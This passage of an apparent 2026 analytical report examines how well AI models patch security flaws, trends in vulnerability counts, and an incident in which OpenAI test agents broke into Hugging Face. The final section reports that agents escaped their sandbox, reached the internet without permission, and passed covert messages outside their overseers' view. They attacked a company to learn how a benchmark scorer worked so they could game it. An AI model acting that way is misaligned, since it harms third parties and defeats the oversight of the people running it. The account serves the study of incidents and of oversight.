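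Each model tried to fix each flaw with nine prompts and in three set-ups: a single try, repeated tries with a tool that checked the patch, and free exploration. With 20 attempts per combination, each model produced 540 patches per flaw, for a total of 6,480 across both models and all flaws. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it, as a mistaken colleague might supply. The group discarded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. Both models then graded the remaining 6,080 patches, including their own, and the group averaged the grades.

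1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the patches removed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but changed something else, such as by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or did both. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down these failures as shares of all patches: 49.3% left the flaw exploitable, 2.3% removed it but added another, and 2.2% left it exploitable and added another. Most failed patches therefore left the original flaw exploitable without adding a new one.

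More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were also fragile, because the model had blocked the route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluated it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, whereas a correct fix would replace the component with a restricted one.

### How a patch can pass its tests and still fail

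Suppose a model has to fix the hospital's letter archive. It gets the proof of concept, a picture that is labeled as 1,000 bytes but contains 5,000. It also gets the archive's existing tests, which open ten sample letters of up to 3,000 bytes. The model adds a line that rejects any picture over 4,000 bytes. The patch passes because the proof of concept no longer crashes the program and the ten letters still open.

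But a picture with a recorded size of 1,000 bytes and an actual size of 3,900 still gets through and overwrites the adjacent memory. The hospital also can no longer archive a genuine letter of 6,000 bytes. A better patch would compare the recorded size with the actual size. Even that patch would be incomplete if the archive also copied pictures when making previews and the model had fixed only the place where the proof of concept crashed.

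*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes many values to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a bundle, but in one situation it didn't. The part of mruby that runs the program needed a bundle and crashed without one. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash but left the compiler unchanged. Other functions could still crash, and some harmless programs would now run with the wrong values without an error message.

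### Was the test fair?

The models' grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post that draws on the paper's later sections. But the two grading errors it documents in most detail made the patches look better than they were. The official fix for Copy Fail, which served as the answer key, had a bug that the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. The models reproduced that bug in 248 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24. If they had noticed it every time, the share of patches with a new flaw would have been about 8% instead of 4.5%. In Chrome, about 40% of the patches that took the right approach moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders counted many of these as clean fixes.

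Other choices made the models look worse. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an Open Source Security Foundation guide, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The reviewers objected that some prompts specified the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings instead of the highest. By their count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, but they acknowledged that this was far too generous a measure of repair.

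The 26% is therefore an average that depends on the mix of good and bad prompts the researchers chose. It is also unclear how much the bad prompts mattered. In the post that 1Password revised in October, correct guidance raises the share of clean fixes to 31% and wrong guidance lowers it to 15%. The hostile post quotes 65.0% and 15.2% from the August paper. The revised post doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the models succeed 65% of the time with good information, a developer can help a lot by investigating the cause first, but if they succeed 31% of the time, most patches will fail anyway.

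Trail of Bits has an interest in the dispute because it works with OpenAI on a project to repair open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised two of that project's patches. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the company's engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes in the first week. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) notes that the 1Password paper's three authors had come from Trail of Bits, as Hussain had. Hussain complains that the paper overlooked earlier research and used "peer review" to describe comments from three people in the industry.

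The study also didn't measure how often human programmers would fail to fix the same six flaws. They would presumably have got some wrong too, as the kernel's maintainers did with Copy Fail.

### Why success rates differ

Opus 4.8 did much better on PatchBench, where Shen and colleagues gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Anthropic's coding agent with Opus 4.8 repaired 56.8% of them. OpenAI's coding agent did best, repairing 59.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newer models that CyberScoop noted were missing from 1Password's study. To count as correct, a patch had to stop many variants of the original crash, produce the right output for harmless inputs and pass the project's own tests. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and increasing the budget fivefold barely helped.

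Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports on a similar test at Northwestern University with 112 real bugs. The researchers ran the models' patches against the tests that maintainers had written for the real fixes. In all three studies, many more patches stopped the supplied attack than repaired the flaw:

| Study and AI system | Stopped the supplied attack | Correct repair |
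|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent | 97% | 59% |
| Shen and colleagues: Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent | 98% | 57% |
| Pogorelec: newest Claude model tested | About 90% | About 61% |
| 1Password: ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 86% (Trail of Bits' count) | 26% |

The 86% covers only about half of 1Password's patches, so the last row is less exact than the others. Still, the models stopped the supplied attack nearly as often in 1Password's study as in the other studies. The much lower rate of correct repairs is probably due to the complicated flaws and misleading prompts 1Password used.

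Success also depends on the kind of flaw and the instructions given. Al-Maamari (2026) found in *Why LLMs Fail* that an older Google model fixed 45% of the Java flaws that caused infinite loops but none of those caused by poor input checking. In the Northwestern test, just telling the agent how to build and test the program raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

Agents can also score well by copying. On an older set of public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the official ones, which the models had probably seen in training. For PatchBench, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code so a memorised patch would no longer fit. At Northwestern, an agent with web access downloaded the official fix.

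These differences make it risky to compare scores from different years. Meta (2025) cites a 15% fix rate for an early Google project. In May 2025, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's coding agent fixed 90% of 40 flaws and Anthropic's fixed 87.5%. Comparing that 90% with the 59% on PatchBench would suggest that AI had become much worse at repair within 16 months, which is very unlikely.

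DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically, provides a better comparison over time because researchers have reused its 63 test crashes. According to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, an older Claude model correctly repaired 33 of them (52%) in 2025, and the best systems repaired about 45 (71%) in early 2026. The team, whose system was among the contest's top three, checked all 630 of the 2026 patches by hand. Even for the best system, about a fifth of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong, most often because they changed the program's normal behaviour.

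The ten systems in that test included Gemini CLI, from Google, and Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub. Gemini CLI scored in the same range as the others. Copilot running OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest model slightly outperformed those companies' own agents, but each system ran only once and the gaps were small enough to be chance. Results depended more on the model than on the agent.

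Writing patches is already cheap. An average attempt cost 1Password $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, so at a 26% success rate a clean patch would cost about $10, but somebody would have to recognise it among three bad ones. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a complicated flaw well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a good one. This is less of a problem for simple flaws, and software can do part of the judging. When Team Atlanta had a model choose among several agents' patches for the same flaw, the chosen patches were usually at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates were enough. Anthropic told 1Password that checkers should run the patched program instead of just reading the code, and that experts should still make the final decision.

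### Patching late or patching untested

A hospital that receives a patch from the archive's maker has to decide whether to test it first. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that somebody attacks the archive through the flaw. Ten days of testing would then carry a nearly 10% risk of an attack. If installing the patch immediately carries a 2% risk of breaking the archive, the hospital should do that, because it can usually go back to the old version but can't get stolen letters back. On the training computer without a network connection, the daily risk of an attack is close to zero, so the hospital should test first.

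The decision is harder for a system that dispenses medicines, because an outage of a few hours could hurt patients. The hospital can avoid part of the problem by disconnecting the system from the internet during testing, or by patching one server first and the others a day later. A three-day federal deadline allows such a short trial but not weeks of testing.

AI makes both options worse, because attackers build exploits sooner and hospitals have more patches to test. A hurried patch may also fail to remove the flaw while showing attackers where it is. In *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, Markovic (2026) writes that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security, who collected the figures, found that fixes for flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities proved broken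 about four times as often as the same makers' other fixes.

Yomtov thinks exploited flaws attract more people who study the patch and find what it missed. More scrutiny may also explain part of the eightfold rise, since AI has made patches easier to check. The figures don't show how many of the broken fixes AI wrote. But incomplete fixes can still cause harm. In February, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the hacking group APT28 was using. The security company Akamai then found a way around the patch. Microsoft fixed this second flaw in April, and it also ended up in CISA's catalogue.

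### The outages of November 2026

In November, several large systems failed within a week. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Officials attributed only the outage at the National Security Agency to security patching:

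| Date | What failed | Officially attributed to patching? |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 or 12 | Microsoft's email and other workplace services | No |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration communications, which grounded flights nationwide | No |
| November 16 | Access to accounts at JPMorgan Chase and other large banks | No, only in anonymous reports |
| November 17 | Apple's iCloud, App Store and Apple Music | No |
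| November 17 | A classified network at the NSA | Yes, by the US director of national intelligence |

*Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the companies and agencies gave ordinary explanations, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release. Network upgrades and software releases can go wrong for reasons unrelated to security flaws.

The claim about the banks comes from the Washington Sun. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) recounts what the Sun's three anonymous sources said: Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix weaknesses found by AI had caused the outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats the claim but doesn't independently confirm it. The claim is plausible, because banks were among the first users of Mythos and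 had many flaws to fix. It would also suit the executives, since patching too eagerly is less embarrassing than mishandling a routine update.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. The NSA's outage supports the warning, but one case doesn't show how large the risk is. To estimate it, someone would have to count the urgent patches that organisations installed without trouble that month, and compare the failure rate of urgent patches with that of patches organisations had time to test.

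## Will the number of new flaws fall?

How long organisations will have to patch at this pace depends on whether the supply of new flaws runs down. In the article on discovery for WeLiveSecurity, Tony Anscombe gives an optimistic answer: discoveries may be heading for a peak, with "a meadow of peace and calm" beyond it. The argument has four premises:

- The software of the past 30 years contains a huge but finite stock of flaws.
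- Human researchers could never find them all, but AI might work through the whole stock.
- After that, only better models would find anything new in old software.
- Developers will use the same AI to remove flaws from new software before they release it.

If all four hold, discoveries will rise while AI works through the old software and then fall to a low level. Anscombe acknowledges that this may be "just a dream, or my misplaced optimism".

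### A model of the peak

Suppose existing software contains 10,000 flaws that today's AI could find. Each year people find and fix 40% of them, and developers add 1,000 new ones. In the first year people find 4,000, which leaves 6,000. New software brings the stock back up to 7,000, so they find 2,800 in the second year and 2,080 in the third. In year n, they find

1,000 + 3,000 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹

The second term shrinks towards zero, so discoveries settle at 1,000 a year, the number of flaws developers add. Searching faster than 40% a year would bring discoveries down to that level sooner but would not lower it. If developers scanned their software before release and so added only 200 flaws a year, discoveries would settle at 200.

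Annual discoveries could also fall far below the peak and still be higher than before AI. If human researchers used to find 5% of a stock of 10,000 flaws each year, they found 500. With AI, people would still find 1,000 a year after clearing the backlog.

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the number of discoveries in each year:

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Long run |
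|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4,000 | 2,800 | 2,080 | 1,648 | 1,389 | 1,000 |
| A better AI model makes 5,000 more flaws findable in year 3 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 4,080 | 2,848 | 2,109 | 1,000 |
| Developers add 3,000 flaws a year | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,360 | 3,216 | 3,130 | 3,000 |
| Half of the flaws found stay unpatched | 4,000 | 2,800 | 2,080 | 1,648 | 1,389 | 1,000 |

A single better AI model causes a second peak in discoveries and delays the decline. But if new models made another 2,000 old flaws findable every year, discoveries would settle at 3,000 a year, just as they would if developers were adding 2,000 more flaws a year.

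When developers add 3,000 flaws a year, most of the decline disappears. Above 4,000, there is no decline, because developers add more flaws than people found in the first year.

Leaving half of the flaws unpatched does not change the number of discoveries, because a flaw counts as new only when it is first found. But after three years there would be 4,440 known flaws without a patch and 4,120 undiscovered ones. The total of 8,560 open flaws would be only 14% lower than at the start, although discoveries would have fallen by almost half. From the fourth year the total would rise again, because developers would add more flaws than people fixed.

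The model unrealistically assumes that people search equally hard every year. If they found 10% of the stock in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% from then on, annual discoveries would rise from 1,000 to 2,000 to 3,600, then fall to 2,560. People have only just begun to search with AI on a large scale, so rising totals in 2026 don't refute Anscombe.

### Microsoft's monthly totals

Anscombe's figures for Microsoft's monthly releases mix two ways of counting. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) counted 200 flaws in the June release, excluding another 360 in browsers. Anscombe's June total of 571 seems to include the browser flaws, while the April and May totals are much closer to counts of Microsoft's own flaws.

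KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) consistently counts the flaws to which Microsoft itself assigned a CVE identifier, each in the month it first appeared. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 such flaws, one fewer than KBY Technologies found for the whole month.

| Month | Anscombe's figure, 2026 | Microsoft's own flaws, 2026 | Microsoft's own flaws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
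| April | 169 | 181 | 132 |
| May | 118 | 162 | 80 |
| June | 571 | 220 | 72 |
| July | 622 | 662 | 137 |
| August | – | 457 | 116 |
| September | – | 998 | 94 |
| October | – | 1,475 | 180 |
| November | – | 1,115 | 71 |

A consistent count shows that the total tripled in July and then more than doubled again by October. Anscombe's figures put the jump in June and show a rise of only 9% in July, which could be mistaken for a sign that the total was nearing a peak.

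The total fell by 24% in November, but this is weak evidence of a peak because it had fallen by 31% in August and then more than doubled in September. Sources also disagree about whether November's total was lower than October's. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) gives 1,094 flaws for November and 1,413 for October. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a higher figure for November and calls it a record.

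Microsoft usually publishes a flaw along with its patch, so these totals also depend on how quickly its engineers produce patches. If the totals had kept pace with the six-week doubling that David Weston reported, July's 662 would have become about 3,000 by October, twice the actual figure. Either fewer flaws came in than Weston's trend implied, or they came in faster than Microsoft could publish fixes. If Microsoft has a queue of unpublished flaws, its monthly totals could stay high even after discoveries begin to fall.

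In May, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) predicted that releases would keep getting larger "for some time". It added that AI was finding more flaws in code that Microsoft had already studied closely.

### The whole catalogue

Microsoft's flaws make up only about a twentieth of the new entries in the CVE catalogue. Monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 39,718 new entries for 2024, 47,801 for 2025 and 106,057 for the first eleven months of 2026.

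Forecasters expected fewer new flaws in 2026. In February, Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reported a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST, the association behind the forecast, later raised its estimate to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). If December's count matches November's, the year's total will be around 123,000, above the top of the February range.

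Growth has slowed, however:

| Month of 2026 | New entries | Change from the month before | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 9,756 | +25% | 1,313 |
| August | 12,252 | +26% | 1,814 |
| September | 14,922 | +22% | 1,557 |
| October | 17,001 | +14% | 1,609 |
| November | 17,223 | +1% | 1,439 |

This pattern could mean that the number of new flaws is approaching a peak, or that software makers and numbering authorities have reached the limit of what they can process. A single slow month can also be misleading. In 2025, the total fell by 29% in November, then reached the year's highest level in December.

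The number of critical flaws is better evidence for Anscombe, because it has been below its August level for three months. Nearly 1,500 of November's entries had no severity score yet, but if they are critical as often as the others, November will still be below August. Microsoft's critical flaws also fell, from 132 in September to 80 in November. Perhaps people searched the most exposed software first and have already found many of its worst flaws. But the mix of software and the organisations that assign the scores also change from month to month.

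Some of the growth early in the year had little to do with new discoveries. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, traced most of it to GitHub, the code-hosting company, which was giving CVE identifiers to flaws it had already published under its own numbers. GitHub assigned 4,313 identifiers from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier. Gamblin concluded that this was "not a vulnerability explosion". The catalogue also includes bugs that may not be security flaws. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, notes that the Linux kernel team knowingly gives identifiers to such bugs on the grounds that any bug could turn out to affect security.

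These explanations do not account for the autumn figures. Gamblin's revised forecast for November was 5,593 entries, less than a third of the actual number. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the current volume to AI searches. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, so if Bressers is right, most of the AI searching happens elsewhere. This is hard to check because a CVE entry need not record how the flaw was found.

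### Searching the same code again

A second AI search of Firefox found more flaws than the first, though it should have found fewer if AI were working through a fixed stock of flaws. According to Gamblin, one of Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and a newer model then found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla still fixed almost 100 flaws in Firefox 160, about half of them of high severity, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

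This looks like the case in which a better model can find more flaws, though Anthropic may also have searched harder the second time. The Arizona State students got a similar increase in the Linux kernel mainly by improving their workflow. In the curl project, by contrast, Mythos found only one minor flaw after other AI scanners had searched the code. Small programs that many people have examined may have few flaws left that current models can find.

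A method that biologists use to count fish can give a rough idea of how many flaws are left to find. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If few do, the lake must contain many more fish than they caught. In Unit 42's test on 14 projects, one model found 235 flaws and another found 139, with at most 46 found by both. If the two searches were independent, the projects contained at least about 710 flaws (235 × 139 / 46). The true number could be lower, because the models may have looked for different kinds of flaw. It could also be higher, because both would tend to find the easy ones.

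The best test of Anscombe's argument would be to run the same model, with the same harness and budget, on each new version of a program and see whether it found fewer flaws each time. Totals from the catalogue cannot show whether fewer flaws remain, because they also change with how hard people search.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Even if AI clears the old flaws, it also helps people write new ones. An undated article, KnowBe4's *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, predicted more than 100,000 CVE entries when the year was on pace for 57,000. Its first reason was that AI would greatly increase the amount of code, and that more code means more bugs, all else being equal. The prediction came true, but not necessarily for that reason, because much of the surge comes from old code, including flaws that had been there for decades. The article also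 says it has no firm figures for how much code AI has added.

The number of flaws that developers add depends on how much code they write, how many flaws each line contains, and how many of those flaws they miss before release. If AI triples the amount of code and the flaw rate stays the same, developers in the model above would have to catch two-thirds of the flaws before release to keep adding 1,000 a year, and 93% to get down to 200.

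The flaw rate is the least certain of these quantities. Anscombe's argument depends partly on whether AI-written code in general has more flaws per line than human code, which the 1Password study cannot establish. In that study, roughly 4.5% to 8% of the AI-written patches added a new flaw, but it tested difficult repairs and had no human comparison.

Anscombe expects developers to scan their code, which is reasonable for Microsoft or Google but less so for the small company that sells the hospital's letter archive. That company would also need someone to check the scan's findings and fix the flaws. People who have never programmed are even less likely to scan their code. A hospital clerk might use AI to write a tool for booking appointments and put it online the same afternoon. Its flaws would probably never appear in the CVE catalogue, because only one hospital uses it. The number of catalogued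 flaws could therefore fall while organisations came to depend on more software that nobody had examined.

Also, scanning before release removes only the flaws that current models can find. If next year's models find more, those flaws will be in software that customers have already installed. Memory-safe languages avoid this problem for the types of errors they prevent.

### A lasting flood or a backlog?

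After Black Hat, Forrester asked whether the industry faced a "vulnpocalypse" or was just clearing a backlog of flaws that AI can now find easily.

In Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026), Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, predicts that the normal number of patches will "continue upward" as more advanced models become available. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws, wrote in September that discovery with AI showed "no signs of slowing down", according to CyberScoop.

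Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, leans towards the view that AI is exposing a backlog of old flaws. In *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, Starks (2026) quotes him as saying that AI had "dragged to the surface" problems that had been latent for decades. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, similarly told SecurityBrief US (2026) that people had become much better at finding flaws and that software had not suddenly become less secure. But Jerry Gamblin, who worked on the same forecast, said in that article that "the rain doesn't stop" in 2026.

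Leverett and Gamblin can both be right, because Leverett explains where the current flaws come from and Gamblin estimates how many to expect this year. A backlog can take years to clear, and the number of newly reported flaws will stay high until then. Narang and Anscombe disagree about what happens afterwards. Narang's prediction holds only if each new generation of models finds many flaws that the previous one missed. Anscombe's holds only if those gains shrink and developers add fewer flaws than they do now.

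The number of new flaws seems likely to stay high for the next year or so under either reading. Newer models are still finding flaws in heavily studied programs such as Firefox, and few people have searched most small packages. After that, there is too little evidence to say that the number will probably return to 2025 levels.

### What attackers gain in the meantime

The number of discoveries could fall without software becoming safer. If the archive's maker ran out of money for scanning, it would find no more flaws, but the program would be as dangerous as before. Changes in how flaws are recorded can also lower the total. According to Rapid7, a surge in browser flaws in June led Microsoft to stop including in its update guide those from Chromium, the code on which its Edge browser is built. Anyone counting them there would have seen the total drop by hundreds.

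Finding flaws can also help attackers. A research agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software without human help. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The discovery put customers who had not yet installed the patch at risk sooner.

Google's researchers suspect that attackers find it easier to have AI study published patches than to look for new flaws. Childs thinks so too, at least for closed-source software such as Windows, where attackers cannot read the original code. Otto quotes Childs warning that fewer zero-days do not mean less exploitation.

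The number of exploited flaws fell slightly by one count and was on pace to rise slightly by another. Microsoft had marked 21 of its own 2026 flaws as exploited by the end of November, compared with 23 a year earlier, although it had published 4.7 times as many flaws. CISA had added 217 flaws from all makers to its catalogue of exploited flaws by November 10, according to Krebs on Security. That is a pace of about 250 a year, compared with the 245 that Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives for 2025.

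Google, however, counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. CISA's catalogue includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started using, so its total could stay level while attackers turn to newer ones. VulnCheck estimates that the exploited share of flaws has held steady at 1.4%, according to Cornelißen, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so a steady share means twice as many are exploited.

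Exploitation has therefore probably increased, though much less than the discovery of flaws in Microsoft's products. So far, attackers seem to gain more from a few published flaws in exposed systems than from the total number of flaws. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that 44% of the year's exploited flaws were in devices at the edge of a network or in tools for managing computers remotely. Many organisations reach these systems over the internet, and an intruder who takes one over often gets privileged access to the rest of the network.

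A hospital that patches slowly could be worse off even after discoveries peak. Criminals can use a published patch to attack its letter archive for as long as the hospital runs the old version, even if nobody finds another flaw in the program.

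## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach: who could have stopped it

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which gave the debate about accountability a real case. No human attacker directed the agents, so the debate was about the people who had set up the test and those who should have been watching it.

The agents escaped their test environment by exploiting flaws in the infrastructure around it, including zero-days that OpenAI could not have patched in advance. But people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and staff there twice let the work continue after a warning.

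### From the first note to the restart

In May, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. Tony Anscombe writes in WeLiveSecurity (2026) that someone had forgotten to supply a file, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI did not intend the task to be impossible.

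The agent could have stopped and reported the problem, but it looked for a way around it, like the imaginary hospital agent that deleted old letters because the disk was full. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had not given them access to.

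A team inside OpenAI saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its investigation, leaves open whether the team reported what it saw. The people who led the response to the next problem, in July, did not know about the message board.

On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

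This was probably the best chance anyone had to prevent the breach. The tool had worked, the responders had found the right cause, and the agents would not reach Hugging Face for another two weeks. The press accounts give no reason for the decision. The activity may have looked like part of the test, since the agents were working on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym and would be expected to show signs of hacking. June 27 was also a Saturday, so there may have been few senior people to ask.

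On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the package store and it failed. The next day, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team closed the route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. It resumed the evaluations on July 7 or 8, depending on the account. By July 8, the agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

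The repair fixed the holes but didn't change the agents' behaviour. The same model resumed the same kind of task, so it was likely to look for other holes. If the people leading the response had known what their colleagues saw in May, they might have asked why the agents kept communicating without permission, and kept the tests off until they had an answer.

### Who noticed the intrusion

On July 9, an agent got into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left unsecured. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. These separate dates seem to be why *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from July 9, while CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, based on Reuters reporting, dates it from July 11.

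METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the benchmark's answers without solving its tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers. They gained nothing, because the version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

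Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sift its security data. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still working their way into OpenAI's own research network.

An alert on July 19 flagged unusual activity at OpenAI, and the company began to stop the test runs. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company publicly admitted its part on July 21. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That credit is fair for the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems but overstated for the breach at Hugging Face, which had stopped the agents on its side a week before OpenAI knew they were there.

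Two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face's announcement. A spokeswoman replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them, CTech reports. The dates OpenAI published in August support Reuters on the timing.

### What Hugging Face found

Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It was still checking whether the agents had reached any partner or customer data. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and it verified that its own software packages were clean. These checks mattered most because many developers download what Hugging Face hosts, and a tampered file could have spread the damage to them. The company still had to rebuild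 the affected machines and replace credentials, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI reported on August 26 that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, and some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had used the word "limited" only for the datasets, and the intrusion as a whole went deeper than that word suggests.

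The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other public services, and they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

The breach could have been much worse. Forlini reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Neither company seems to have made the agents do this, so it can't be counted on in a future breach.

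Hugging Face had some power to limit the harm. The agents used flaws in its handling of datasets, which it has since fixed. It also promised that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests that alerts had been slower at weekends, and July 11 was a Saturday. But Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running the test and could not have stopped the agents from getting out.

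### The August talk and the August report

Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI described the incident at Black Hat on August 5. The organisers had approached the company and asked it to speak, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI published its written report three weeks later, by which time 15 state attorneys general had asked for more details. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) and Forrester both covered the talk, and what they understood about the warnings differs from what the report disclosed:

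| Question | The talk, as people reported it | The report of August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff know about the messages before July 4? | No (Cybersecurity Dive) | Yes, a team saw some in late May (OpenAI) |
| Did anything trigger an alert? | No (Forrester) | Yes, on June 27 (Axios) |
| What led OpenAI to act? | The outage of July 4 (Axios) | The same outage, a week after staff let the flagged run continue (CyberScoop) |

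The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. The speakers may have meant only that no tool had identified the message board as the agents' communications system. The June alert came from an ordinary cybersecurity monitor, and Forrester adds that there are no established methods for detecting agents that quietly set up such a system. The investigation was also unfinished, and the speakers may not have known about the alert.

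Still, because of the omission, a security manager who hears that nothing triggered an alert will conclude that the company needed better detection. If they knew about June 27, they would ask who was allowed to stop the run and why nobody did.

Even in August, OpenAI did not give the alert much prominence. The timeline in its summary has 16 entries and goes straight from June 26 to July 4. But OpenAI was franker in the summary about the early signs as a whole. It had conceded in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it changed "could" to "should".

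The account of the warnings also comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research investigated only the period from July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the team's observations in May, the June 27 decision or the first days after the outage.

### Would automated defence have stopped it?

OpenAI's main conclusion at Black Hat was that defence has to become as automated as attack. Dalton expected criminals to deploy groups of cooperating agents soon and recommended that defenders use agents to write security fixes.

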